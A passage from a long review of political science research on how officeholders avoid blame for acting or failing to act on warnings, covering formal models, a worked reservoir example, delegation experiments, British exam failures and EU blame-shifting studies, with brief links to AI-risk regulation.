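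Voters can learn about a president's views from a bill that never becomes law. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, modelled a Congress that sends the president a bill to sign or veto. Each side knows what the other wants, but voters do not know how extreme the president is. The president wants to look moderate, and Congress wants the president to look extreme. Congress therefore sometimes writes a bill it knows the president will veto, even though both sides would have preferred a compromise to the existing law.

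Legislators who vote for a tariff and count on a veto are protecting themselves, but in Groseclose and McCarty's model, Congress seeks the veto to hurt the president. They tested one prediction of the model on data from 1956 to 1992 and found that a president's approval fell by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill. That fits the model, but approval could also have fallen simply because voters liked the bill. If the model is right, a legislature may fail to act on a danger because one side gains more from the quarrel than from a law.

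### Acting on a threat that may not be real

The model in *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) comes closest to the governor's problem. A disaster may be on its way, and the incumbent can pay to prevent it. An incumbent who waits loses office if the disaster strikes, which has probability p. An incumbent who acts loses office only if there was never any danger and voters find this out. If there was no danger, voters find this out with probability v. Acting is therefore safer for the incumbent when p is greater than (1 − p) × v, or equivalently when p is greater than v/(1 + v).

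If voters always find out whether a disaster would have happened without action, the incumbent acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If they find out half the time, the threshold falls to a probability of one third. If they never find out, the incumbent acts on any risk at all, because nobody can show that the money was wasted. For example, when a floodgate holds back all the water, voters can't tell whether the town would have flooded without it.

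These voters judge only the outcome. Fishman and Klunover also considered voters who ask whether the decision shows that the incumbent is well informed, and found that such voters get worse decisions. Uninformed incumbents cannot adjust to the actual risk, so they always make the same decision. If they always act, voters take acting as a sign of ignorance and reject anyone who does it, so even well-informed incumbents stop acting. In equilibrium, incumbents either always act or never act, whatever they know about the danger.

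The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. Acting usually brings immediate complaints, whether or not it was necessary, and an incumbent who waited may escape much of the blame for a disaster.

### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration. Its numbers are made up, and it comes from no published model.

Suppose the governor can lower the reservoir partway, which would halve the chance p that the dam fails. Doing so would anger the farmers and bring the governor 10 units of blame for certain, plus another 40 if the dam failed anyway. If the governor waits and the dam fails, the public assigns 60 units of blame, of which the governor receives a share s. The governor earns no credit for acting, in line with evidence cited by Fishman and Klunover that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

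- Expected blame from acting: 10 + (p/2) × 40 = 10 + 20p
- Expected blame from waiting: 60 × s × p

Acting brings less blame only if p exceeds 10/(60s − 20).

| Governor's share of the blame after waiting (s) | Chance of failure above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| One third or less | Acting never pays |

Suppose that lowering the water costs society 50 and a dam failure costs it 1,000. Halving the chance of failure saves society 500p on average, so acting is worthwhile when p is above 10 percent. Between 10 and 25 percent, however, even a governor who would take all the blame for a disaster does better by waiting. At 20 percent, waiting costs society 200 on average and acting costs it 150, but the governor expects 12 units of blame from waiting and 14 from acting. At the engineers' original estimate of one in fifty, waiting is better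 for both society and the governor.

**Delegation.** Suppose a national agency inspects the dam and gives advice, but only the governor can order the water lowered. If the governor waits and the dam fails, the governor can point to the agency's inspections, so s might fall from 1 to 0.6. The farmers would still blame the governor for any decision to lower the water. The threshold then rises from 25 to 63 percent.

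Delegation favours waiting here because the agency takes blame only for waiting. If it also controlled the water level and absorbed half the blame for either choice, both sides of the comparison would halve and the threshold would stay at 25 percent. If it absorbed six of the farmers' ten units of blame and no other blame, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, the same as society's. Giving an agency the power to impose losses can therefore make action more likely.

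The agency may also fight back. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), a study of scientific advisers, uses the term "biting back" for experts who return the blame to the politicians. In that case, s falls less than the governor hoped. *Citizens Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) examines empirically how much delegation lowers blame.

**Short terms of office.** Suppose that any failure is equally likely to come in each of the next ten years, and that voters blame only the governor in office at the time. A governor with eight years left has an s of 0.8 and acts above 36 percent. With four years left, s is 0.4 and the governor is never better off acting.

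This overstates the effect, because a governor who acted and then left office would also escape blame for a later failure. With that correction, the thresholds are 31 percent for an eight-year term and 63 percent for a four-year term. Waiting still becomes more attractive as the term gets shorter, because acting angers the farmers immediately, while the disaster may happen under a successor.

The same arithmetic can also lead a governor to act too often. After a dam bursts two valleys away, the farmers' complaints might bring only 2 units of blame. A governor who would bear all the blame for a failure would then act on any risk above 5 percent, including some too small for acting to benefit society on balance.

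### The option value of waiting

A governor who cared nothing about blame might still wait because of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, starts from the standard economic result that a firm that cannot recover an investment and is unsure of the return should generally require more than a positive expected profit before committing.

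In the dam example, suppose the engineers think the dam is equally likely to be weak or sound. A weak dam has a 24 percent chance of failing and a sound one has none, so the average chance is 12 percent. Lowering the water now costs society 110 on average, 50 for the measure and 60 for the remaining risk. Never lowering it costs 120 on average. If the government instead waits for a free six-month study that reveals whether the dam is weak, and lowers the water only if it is, the average cost falls to 85.

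Waiting is therefore best unless the six months add more than five percentage points to a weak dam's chance of failing. That limit is lower if the government can take a cheap temporary precaution. If lowering the water during the study and refilling the reservoir afterwards costs 5, doing so is better than simply waiting when the delay would add more than one point to the risk.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier work that not every postponed decision is a real option. To hold one, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a genuine decision to make at the end. An announcement that the government will "keep the matter under review" may meet none of these conditions. The paper also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, a limited trial that costs something and from which the firm learns about its own operations.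 A firm that only waits can watch the technology improve but gains no experience of using it.

Option value can favour restricting a new technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm, such as an AI company, that can expand a technology but never shrink it. People learn about the technology's dangers partly by using it on a larger scale and partly as time passes. Holding the scale down preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but it delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good. It may also give people time to develop protective measures.

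In one model, a firm may care too little about harm to others, and the regulator does not know exactly what the firm wants or how it learns. The regulator provably gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

A government that waits to regulate such a technology may be letting the irreversible step happen. The proof assumes that nobody can undo the expansion. If companies can easily withdraw a technology but legislators would struggle to repeal a bad law, option value favours waiting to regulate. Much of the disagreement about waiting is over whether the technology or the law is harder to reverse.

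### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Before the study, both explanations predict that the governor will wait. Society gains from waiting for the result, and the average risk of 12 percent is below the 25 percent at which a governor who bears all the blame would act. The two predictions differ if the study finds that the dam is weak. The risk is then 24 percent, well above the 10 percent at which society would gain from acting, but the governor still expects slightly less blame from waiting than from acting.

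Publishing the study could change that, because voters are harsher on someone who ignored a clear warning. If a failure after waiting then brought 75 units of blame instead of 60, the governor's threshold for acting would fall to 18 percent and the governor would act. A governor who fears blame may therefore prefer not to order the study, or to keep it secret, while one who is waiting for information wants the study as soon as possible.

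| Situation | Waiting for information | Avoiding blame |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible | Wait | Wait, if acting now would bring enough blame |
| No useful evidence will arrive in time | Decide now on the present odds | Wait, unless p is above the officeholder's own threshold |
| Evidence puts p above society's threshold but below the officeholder's | Act | Keep waiting |
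| A cheap, reversible precaution is available | Take it if the delay is risky | Take it only if few people will object |
| An election or a new agency changes who would take the blame | No change | Conduct changes with s |
| The public is alarmed about a very small risk | Wait | Act |

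## Experiments on whether citizens shift their blame

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that a national agency's inspections lowered the governor's share of the blame from 1 to 0.6. To measure such effects, researchers describe a failure to volunteers, randomly vary what they say about who was in charge, and ask how much the politicians are to blame. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in blame too large to be chance must come from the wording.

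### Potholes in England

James and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in England from an online panel and asked them to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected local politicians paid for street repairs out of taxes. Participants looked at three photographs of badly damaged roads and rated their quality, on average, below 9 out of 100. Each then read a notice from the town's website. For a quarter of participants, the notice omitted who ran street maintenance. For the others, it named the politicians themselves, a unit inside the local government, or a private company under contract. Participants then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), for matters such as the repair budget and the state of the roads in the photographs.

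| Who ran the service, according to the notice | Average blame of politicians | Difference from politicians running it (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The politicians | 80.6 | – |
| A private company | 77.9 | −2.7 (−6.3 to +0.9) |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 | −4.2 (−7.8 to −0.5) |
| No information | 75.4 | −5.2 (−8.8 to −1.5) |

Politicians who delegated the service to the in-house unit received about four points less blame than those who ran it themselves. The drop for those who used the private company was smaller and could have been due to chance. James and colleagues concluded that politicians can protect themselves by delegating to public managers but not by hiring a firm. They suspected that people who disliked private involvement in public services blamed the politicians for choosing it. In a 2012 poll, 40 percent of respondents were concerned about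 private companies providing public services, while 27 percent were concerned about charities and voluntary organisations doing so.

The contrast between the two kinds of delegation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. James and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the gap between the in-house unit and the private company was not statistically significant. The interval for the company extends to −6.3, so the data are compatible with contracting working as well as in-house delegation, or better.

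Delegation also reduced blame only in comparison with politicians who said they ran the service. Naming the in-house unit raised blame by one point compared with saying nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people don't know who manages their street repairs, and a politician gains nothing by telling such voters about the delegation. Politicians who had promised to take personal charge of the roads, perhaps hoping for credit, have more reason to mention it.

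Even when the comparison is with hands-on politicians, the drop is only from 80.6 to 76.4, or about 5 percent. If the governor's share of the blame fell by the same proportion, the threshold for acting on the dam would barely rise.

### The replication, and a death in custody

In *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants in the original's Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. They found, as in the original, that politicians can reduce blame by telling people about delegation. Contracting out also reduced blame, which it had not done in the original. Shifting blame generally worked less well in East Asia, as they had expected because of cultural differences.

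The original study's small sample could explain why the two studies disagree, though opinion about private contractors may also have changed between them. The original had 250 people in each group, too few to detect a drop of two or three points reliably. The replication had more than three times as many participants in all. Together, the studies suggest that both kinds of delegation lower blame somewhat, and they give little reason to think in-house delegation works better. In the original, politicians' blame scores stayed above 75 whatever the notice said.

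Using a contractor can reduce the blame a government receives for a death, as well as for minor failures such as potholes. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (2023), Zachary Mohr and three colleagues asked people to read about a death while prisoners were being moved. Across versions of the story, either the corrections department or a contractor ran the transport, and the victim was either another prisoner or a civilian. Participants blamed the government significantly less when a contractor ran the transport. However, the experiment measured blame of a government and not of a particular politician.

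The usual explanation for shifts in blame is that people blame politicians less when they think the politicians had less control. Marvel and Girth (2015) tested this in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, using a survey about a poor public service. They varied whether a public agency or a contractor provided the service and how many links separated the politicians from the provider. For example, the chain is longer when a governor funds a regional authority that hires a consulting firm to inspect a dam than when the governor's own engineers inspect it. If control matters, a longer chain should mean less blame. The study found only mixed support for the theory, so a governor could not safely assume that each extra layer would reduce blame.

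In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) told 2,277 people in Germany that satisfaction with street cleanliness in a town had either risen or fallen. Participants held the cleaning service highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible than the service, but gave the mayor more responsibility for a rise than for a fall. Even so, they were more willing to punish both the mayor and the service for a decline than to reward them for an improvement, and holding someone responsible predicted punishment more strongly than reward. This supports negativity bias in people's judgments, though it is not evidence of how they would vote.

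### Blaming Brussels for a bank bailout

Governments can also pass responsibility upward. After the banking crisis of 2010–12, European governments gave the European Union authority over their roughly 130 largest banks. *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a national government would lose less support over a failed bank if the EU had been supervising it.

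In the summer of 2024, 1,724 adults in Germany took part in a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between profiles whose features vary at random. Each participant saw eleven pairs of imaginary political parties and said which party they would support, if either. The profiles gave each party's views and whether it was in government. They also described conditions before the election, including who supervised the banks and whether taxpayers had paid for a bailout. If voters shift blame to the EU, a governing party should lose less support over a bailout when the EU supervises the banks.

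Sadeh and colleagues did not find that EU supervision protected governing parties from losing support over a bailout. Support fell by 0.12 on the scale of their statistical model under national supervision, and by 0.19 when the EU did most or all of the supervising, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sadeh and colleagues say that a bailout loses a governing party 12 to 18 percent of its support. Those figures resemble raw coefficients from a probit model, a method for analysing yes-or-no choices, which are not percentages. Coefficients of 0.12 to 0.18 would mean a loss of at most about five to seven percentage points. Sadeh and colleagues also say that EU supervision made the loss worse, but the clearest evidence of this concerns governing parties hostile to the EU. Such a party may have especially angered voters by handing power to Brussels and then needing their money.

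The failure of blame shifting in Germany leaves open whether the strategy works in other countries. Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany as an unlikely place to find blame shifting, partly because an independent national authority already supervises German banks. Success there would have suggested that the strategy works widely.

Party support is also a problematic measure of blame, because a bailout reduced support for parties outside government too. In one comparison, large governing parties lost only about half as much support as all the others. Participants seem to have turned against politicians in general, or perhaps some approved of a government that rescued the banks. If they were not blaming the government in particular, it had little blame to shift to the EU.

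### Letting someone else be unfair

Surveys record what people say about blame, while laboratory games let researchers observe people paying to punish someone and see whether the threat of punishment makes others delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied both punishment and delegation in a game with 920 students in Zurich.

Each group of four students had a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. The decider could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and the delegate and 1 for each recipient. In some versions the decider could also hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. In versions with punishment, one recipient, chosen at random, could spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points from other players. In most versions a point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

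When the delegate chose the unfair split, recipients punished mainly the delegate and almost spared the decider. Delegating was profitable for the decider, because about 40 percent of delegates chose unfairly. Before any punishment, a decider who delegated could expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 points, compared with 5 for a fair split. A decider who personally chose the unfair split received 9 points but also drew the punishment.

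Deciders delegated three times as often in games where recipients could punish as in games where they couldn't. This comparison is the strongest evidence about motive. Expertise cannot explain the difference, because the delegate knew nothing that the decider didn't. Field studies rarely isolate the motive this clearly.

The recipients in Zurich could see exactly what had happened and knew that the decider and the delegate both gained from the unfair split, but they still punished mainly the person who made the final choice. Plausible deniability, the mechanism in Fox and Jordan's model, therefore cannot explain the result.

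Bartling and Fischbacher then changed the game to find the limits of this protection.

- **Delegating to chance.** The decider could hand the choice to a die with a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. This shifted some of the punishment, but less than handing the choice to a person did. An automatic rule may therefore protect a politician less than an official with discretion.
- **No way to be unfair directly.** The decider could only choose fairly or delegate, which made delegation the less kind of the two options. Recipients punished delegation slightly more than before.
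- **Repetition.** Students played ten rounds with changing partners. Recipients did not come to punish delegation more as they gained experience, while deciders used it more and more.

To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher measured a player's responsibility by how much the player's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Choosing the unfair split makes that outcome certain, while delegating leaves the choice to someone who may choose fairly. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the result was or how unkind the player's intentions were.

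Oexl and Grossman (2012) found that passing a decision to someone who can only do harm still protects the decider, contrary to what that reasoning predicts. In their game, the decider could act through an intermediary who had no power to make the outcome fair. Recipients still punished selfish deciders less when the deciders used the intermediary. If the intermediary had to choose between two unfair outcomes, recipients punished him or her more than if the decider had chosen directly. So people consider who changed the odds, but they also respond to who appears to have made the last choice, even if that person had almost no choice.

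A governor could exploit this by ordering an agency to choose between keeping the reservoir full and keeping it nearly full, either of which would satisfy the farmers. If the dam failed, the public might direct some of its anger at the agency, even though the agency never had a safe option. In real politics, however, the agency could tell reporters what its instructions had been.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients about an unfair division. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. *Shifting blame* traces the extra punishment to the spokespersons' style of delivery.

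Delegation also reduces the credit people get for good decisions. In *Receiving credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) found that people earned higher rewards for making a fair decision themselves than for having a delegate make it. Fiorina assumed in his model that an agency absorbs some of both the credit and the blame, and the laboratory evidence supports both parts.

### Appointing an inquiry

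Experimenters have studied delay much less than delegation. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) comes closest to testing it, using British public inquiries. After a disaster or scandal, the minister responsible can often decide whether to hold an inquiry, even if he or she may be partly at fault. Critics suspect ministers of appointing inquiries to escape blame.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan ran two web experiments with 474 British citizens. Participants did not hold a minister less responsible if the minister appointed an inquiry as soon as the affair became public, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan had predicted they would. Inquiry reports also carried no more weight than political speeches that made the same points in equivalent words. He had expected the reports to carry more because people think judges are impartial. Participants found an inquiry credible if they could accept its conclusions.

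Being cleared by an inquiry is of limited value to a government, because the people who most need convincing are the least likely to believe the report. Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert, largely cleared the government in January 2004, but many newspapers called his report a whitewash.

However, Sulitzeanu-Kenan lists four ways in which an inquiry might help a minister in the short term.

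1. It can take the heat out of the political argument by suggesting that someone is dealing with the matter.
2. It can buy time, during which anger may cool, an election may pass or the minister may change jobs.
3. It can make the minister look like a concerned outsider instead of a suspect.
4. It can block other investigations, such as one by a parliamentary committee.

The experiment tested only the third. Participants answered questions minutes after reading about an inquiry, so their answers cannot show what happens to blame after two years. That requires records of real events, and press coverage gives little support to the idea that inquiries make a scandal fade. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Scything the grass* (2007) followed 40 British events and found that press attention declined no faster after an inquiry.

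None of these experiments measured how people judge an official who orders a study before anything has gone wrong. A minister who appoints an inquiry after a disaster is already under suspicion, but a governor who asks for an eighteen-month study of an intact dam may look prudent, and will be in trouble mainly if the dam fails before the study is finished.

### Accepting the blame

If tactics for avoiding blame work only moderately well, a politician might do better to accept the blame. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022), David Miller and Andrew Reeves used survey experiments to compare the two responses to a crisis. People rated leaders who accepted responsibility more favourably than those who deflected it.

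This can be reconciled with the pothole experiment, in which politicians received about five more points of blame if they ran the service themselves than if the notice didn't mention who ran it. A voter can think that a governor is at fault and still respect her for admitting it. The English participants learned who had been managing the roads before they failed and rated how much the politicians were to blame, whereas Miller and Reeves studied what leaders said afterwards and how people rated them as leaders.

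One reason politicians still deflect blame is that deflection sometimes keeps the public from connecting them with the failure at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the governor would lose 6 units of support by admitting to having ignored the engineers' report, none if a denial holds, and 15 if a reporter finds the report after a denial. Denial then loses less support on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40 percent. Participants in a survey experiment all read about the failure and the leader's response, so the experiment measures how deflection compares with acceptance once people are paying attention, but not how often deflection would have kept them from paying attention.

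Admitting fault also has consequences for politicians that a favourable rating doesn't offset. An admission can help people suing the government, and it gives opponents a quotation for their advertisements. Party colleagues may want a denial, because one minister's confession can damage the rest of the cabinet. A leader who accepts responsibility for a serious failure may face calls to resign.

Hood and colleagues predicted that politicians would retreat in stages, from denial to excuses to accepting responsibility. This makes sense if politicians think they can still accept responsibility later. Miller and Reeves give them a reason to doubt the value of doing so, but their experiments don't measure how much credit a leader still gets for accepting responsibility only after months of denial.

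Some deflection is also accurate. A governor whose predecessor hid the engineers' report would mislead the public by taking all the blame.

### What politicians say about their own results

In most of these experiments, citizens judge politicians. Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2024), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, surveyed politicians instead. In late 2020 they told 1,073 local politicians in Norway that school results in their municipality were better or worse than those of comparable neighbours. They asked what best explained the results, and respondents could select several answers. They also reminded about half the respondents that school results matter to voters.

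Across both versions, 86 percent of the politicians named the school staff, 61 percent the parents, 44 percent regional or national government, 37 percent the local governing majority and 23 percent the local opposition. Local politicians control school budgets and staffing within national limits, but the low figure for the governing majority probably reflects most respondents' belief that teachers matter more than councillors, rather than scapegoating of teachers. The politicians credited school staff with good results even more than they blamed them for bad ones, and the reminder about voters made no difference.

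The politicians did not blame local rivals more for bad results either. Schönhage and colleagues attribute this to Norway's consensus politics, in which local parties often have to work together. When results were bad, members of the governing majority even named the majority as a cause more often than its opponents did.

Blame for higher levels of government was more partisan. When a politician's party was outside the national government, bad results raised the odds of naming higher government as responsible by about 36 percent, compared with good results. When the party was in the national government, bad results lowered those odds by about a third. The politicians therefore treated opponents on their own council more fairly than national ministers from another party.

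Sincere bias could also produce this pattern, because partisans tend to believe the other side causes failures. Schönhage and colleagues point out that such bias should have affected views of local rivals just as much, which suggests that strategy played some part. Their survey was anonymous, so respondents gained nothing by shifting blame, while politicians facing a reporter would have more reason to do so.

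### From potholes to warnings

Participants in all these experiments judged results they already knew. A government that receives a risk signal about frontier AI has to decide before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Its decision depends partly on the blame it would face for a costly precaution, but vignettes about damaged roads measure only how people divide blame after harm has occurred.

Potholes also appear on roads that the government maintains, whereas private companies build frontier AI, so much of the public would have someone else to blame before any politician spoke. Contracting out is a poor comparison because a government chooses its contractors and can dismiss them. Bank supervision is closer because private firms take the risks and the government's failure is in overseeing them. But the German participants did not single out governing parties for blame over a bailout, so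 that experiment gives little guidance on how much blame an AI regulator would absorb.

These findings are also hard to extend to catastrophes. Participants gave the politicians of Normaltown about 78 out of 100 points of blame for bad roads, which leaves little room on the scale for a catastrophe. An online vignette also cannot properly test Hinterleitner and Sager's expectation that tactics matter less after very large losses, because reading about a disaster is very different from living through one.

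People also know what a decent road looks like, so they can tell when officials have fallen short, but they have no such standard for an unprecedented harm. After the event, the warning may look obvious even to people who would have dismissed it shortly before. How harshly they judged an officeholder would then depend on how credible the warning seemed in hindsight, and none of the experiments varied that.

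The laboratory findings probably carry over to AI better than the survey numbers, because they don't depend on any particular service. Students in Zurich had no experience of the game, and they still directed their anger at whoever made the final choice. If voters do the same after an AI disaster, an agency with clear authority to decide would protect ministers more than one that only gave advice. But an experimenter tells participants exactly who decided, whereas ministers, regulators and companies would all argue about that after a real disaster.

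Researchers could study the problem more directly with an experiment about a dam. They would tell participants that engineers had warned the dam might fail, and vary the stated chance from one in fifty to one in four. In different versions, the governor would lower the water, hand the decision to an agency, order a study or do nothing. Some participants would judge the governor before learning the outcome, and the rest after reading that the dam had failed or that it had held for ten years. Their answers would show how much they blame the governor for lowering the water when the dam holds, and how much ordering a study reduces the blame when it fails. The experiment would still leave out opposition leaders, who would use the engineers' report against the governor after a real failure.

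## Press and voting records of real episodes

Experiments leave out what happens after a real failure, when opposition leaders attack, reporters look for documents and sacked officials give interviews. To study this, researchers classify newspaper coverage of a failure or compare election results with what governments did. Researchers can't assign real failures at random, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what made blame rise or fall.

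### Two exam failures

Hood and colleagues predicted that officials facing blame would retreat in stages, from denial to excuses to accepting responsibility, and tested this on two failures of school-leaving exams in Britain.

In August 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority, a new public body with a new computer system, issued missing or incomplete results to 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates. In England two years later, critics accused exam boards of shifting grade boundaries, perhaps to quieten complaints that exams had become too easy. Re-grading eventually raised the overall grades of 1,945 students. Both errors put university places at risk.

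Hood and colleagues collected every story on the affair from six newspapers for about a hundred days after each set of results. This gave them 431 stories in Scotland and 231 in England. They graded each day's coverage on a five-level "blame thermometer". At the lowest level, even the government's usual opponents were quiet. At the highest, its own loyalists had turned on it and critics were demanding resignations. They combined the number of stories with the level to get a blame score for each day. They also sorted each public response by ministers and exam officials into the three stages.

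Ministers followed the predicted retreat only loosely. In both countries they announced inquiries before they tried denying there was a serious problem. They then took two to three weeks to accept full responsibility and tried most of the other responses first. In England they went back to denial near the end, when fewer students turned out to be affected than feared. Hood and colleagues suggest ministers could skip the opening denial because they had exam officials to blame. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but accepting responsibility at the start would have counted against the theory, and neither minister did so.

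The exam bodies fitted the prediction less well. The Scottish authority's chief executive resigned on the third day. The English regulator, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, never accepted responsibility.

To see whether the responses worked, Hood and colleagues used a time-series model that predicts each day's blame from the previous day's. They checked whether blame moved unexpectedly on the day after a minister did something notable. They found no effect from any of the eleven moments they tested in Scotland, but found one from seven of the twelve in England. The English score typically moved about 10 points a day at random.

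| Day | What the English education minister did | Change in the next day's blame score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +29 |
| 36 | Denied interfering and ordered partial re-marking | +34 |
| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38 |
| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the regulator | −44 |
| 40 | Denied involvement and offered to release minutes | −9 |
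| 46 | Attacked the complaints of the regulator's sacked chairman | −28 |
| 63 | Promised help with university places | −16 |

Hood and colleagues point out that four of the five calming responses included some practical remedy. But the response on day 36 also included one, and blame rose. Three of the calming responses also included a flat denial. The scores look much like those of a controversy that grew until day 37 and then died down. The model allows for blame carrying over from one day to the next, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the minister's words from that of other news that week.

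The results still cast doubt on whether presentation protects ministers from blame. Nothing ministers said in Scotland measurably changed the level of blame, and in England the plainest denials came just before blame rose. Neither the sacking of the regulator's chairman nor the minister's own resignation had a measurable effect.

Hood and colleagues also conclude that appointing an inquiry did little to calm the press in the short term. Their table makes this less clear, because the minister announced the independent inquiry on day 37, just before one of the largest falls. He promised a remedy in the same announcement, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. Neither country set up a fully independent judicial inquiry, which might have had more effect.

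### Why delegation did not save the English minister

In England, three exam boards graded the papers and the regulator supervised the boards, whereas in Scotland one authority handled everything. The English minister, Estelle Morris, therefore had more organisations to blame, and if delegation protects ministers, she should have been safer than her Scottish counterpart.

Education secretary Estelle Morris sacked the exam regulator's chairman, Sir William Stubbs, on day 45 of the 2002 A-level grading affair. Stubbs denied responsibility and accused ministers of interfering, which gave her new allegations to answer. She could not dismiss the head of the exam board at the centre of the affair, because the board was not a public body. The prime minister apologised on day 50, while Morris was still blaming "the system", and she resigned on day 71.

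In Scotland, where the error affected far more students, no minister resigned. Henry McLeish, the minister for lifelong learning, publicly accepted responsibility on days 13 and 14. That October he became First Minister, the head of the Scottish government. The education minister, Sam Galbraith, moved to another post in the reshuffle that followed.

This comparison is a weak test, as Hood and colleagues recognise. Either Morris or Galbraith might have fared differently in the other's job. But the English case shows how a delegate can become dangerous, because a sacked chairman knows what ministers said in private and no longer has a job to protect.

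### Blame shifted and blame obscured

In *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (2023), Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues tried to measure separately two ways that delegation might protect a government from blame. In blame shifting, critics complain as much as before, but about the body that now does the job. In blame obfuscation, they complain less about anyone, because the job is now done out of public view and nobody is clearly responsible.

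Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expected blame to shift when governments rely on a body they do not control, such as a central bank. They expected it to be obscured when governments rely on someone outside their own institutions, such as a foreign force or a private company. Journalists and opposition parties watch such outsiders less closely than they watch their own government.

They tested this on two European Union policies, comparing the year after one arrangement began with the year after governments came to rely on another.

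- **Bailouts.** From May 2010 the member states lent to indebted eurozone countries through funds that their own governments controlled. From July 2012 the European Central Bank, which is independent, took a leading part by promising to do whatever was needed to save the euro.
- **Sea borders.** From November 2014 the EU's border agency, Frontex, ran a patrol operation in the Mediterranean. From February 2017 the member states paid and trained the Libyan coast guard to stop migrants' boats.

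The researchers searched seven newspapers, two each from Germany, France and Austria and one from Britain, and found 424 statements that held somebody responsible.

| Policy and period | Statements | Blaming member governments | Blaming the newer body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailouts, after May 2010 | 112 | 69 (62%) | Central bank: 9 (8%) |
| Bailouts, after July 2012 | 89 | 30 (34%) | Central bank: 38 (43%) |
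| Sea borders, after November 2014 | 164 | 63 (38%) | Libya: 2 (1%) |
| Sea borders, after February 2017 | 59 | 18 (31%) | Libya: 18 (31%) |

Both predictions held. On the bailouts, total blame fell only slightly, a drop that could be due to chance, but the governments' share nearly halved. Some of the central bank's new critics were themselves in government. Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister, reportedly complained that the bank was endangering its own independence. On the sea borders, the governments' share hardly changed, but total blame fell by almost two thirds. Because ministers faced so little blame, they rarely shifted it to the Libyans.

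The evidence for blame shifting is the stronger of the two. In 2012 the central bank announced its own programme, and governments went along with it. They did not create the bank that year or give it a new task by law. Blame went to the institution that acted, but a government planning ahead cannot count on another institution to step in.

The drop in blame over the borders may have a simpler explanation. In April 2015, during the first period, a boat sank off Libya and more than 800 people drowned. Newspapers would have printed more accusations that year whoever was patrolling. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues acknowledge that both crises eased over time, but reply that blame over the bailouts stayed fairly constant, which suggests that easing alone does not explain the drop. This argument holds only if the two crises eased by similar amounts.

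Their sample also has no newspapers from Greece or Italy, the countries most affected by the two policies.

### When governments appoint inquiries

Records of inquiries come closer to showing motive. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), Sulitzeanu-Kenan modelled when British governments appoint an inquiry after a crisis. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention to the issue and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

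Media attention is ambiguous evidence of blame avoidance, because a government that only wanted to learn from its mistakes would also investigate the most prominent disasters. The role of popularity is harder to explain as a desire to learn, because a government's standing in the polls has no bearing on the need to find out why a ferry sank. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, a later review chapter, likewise notes that patterns of blame predict whether a government will appoint an inquiry.

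Counting inquiries does not show how often governments delay. An inquiry gives a minister time, but an independent chair may end up blaming the minister. A government that fears blame could therefore appoint an inquiry to postpone the argument or refuse one to avoid the report.

The timing of an inquiry can suggest a motive other than delay. Iceland set up a commission within three months of its banks collapsing in October 2008. Ireland's parliament began its banking inquiry only in late 2014, when the parties that had been in opposition during the crash were in government and an election was a little over a year away. An inquiry at that point may embarrass the previous government, which would make it closer to scapegoating than to delay.

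### Votes for relief, but not for preparedness

Election results offer a more direct test of what politicians gain by acting on a warning. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters reward a president's party for disaster spending, and whether it matters if the money is spent before or after the disaster.

The study matched presidential election results from about 3,100 counties between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training and emergency planning. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

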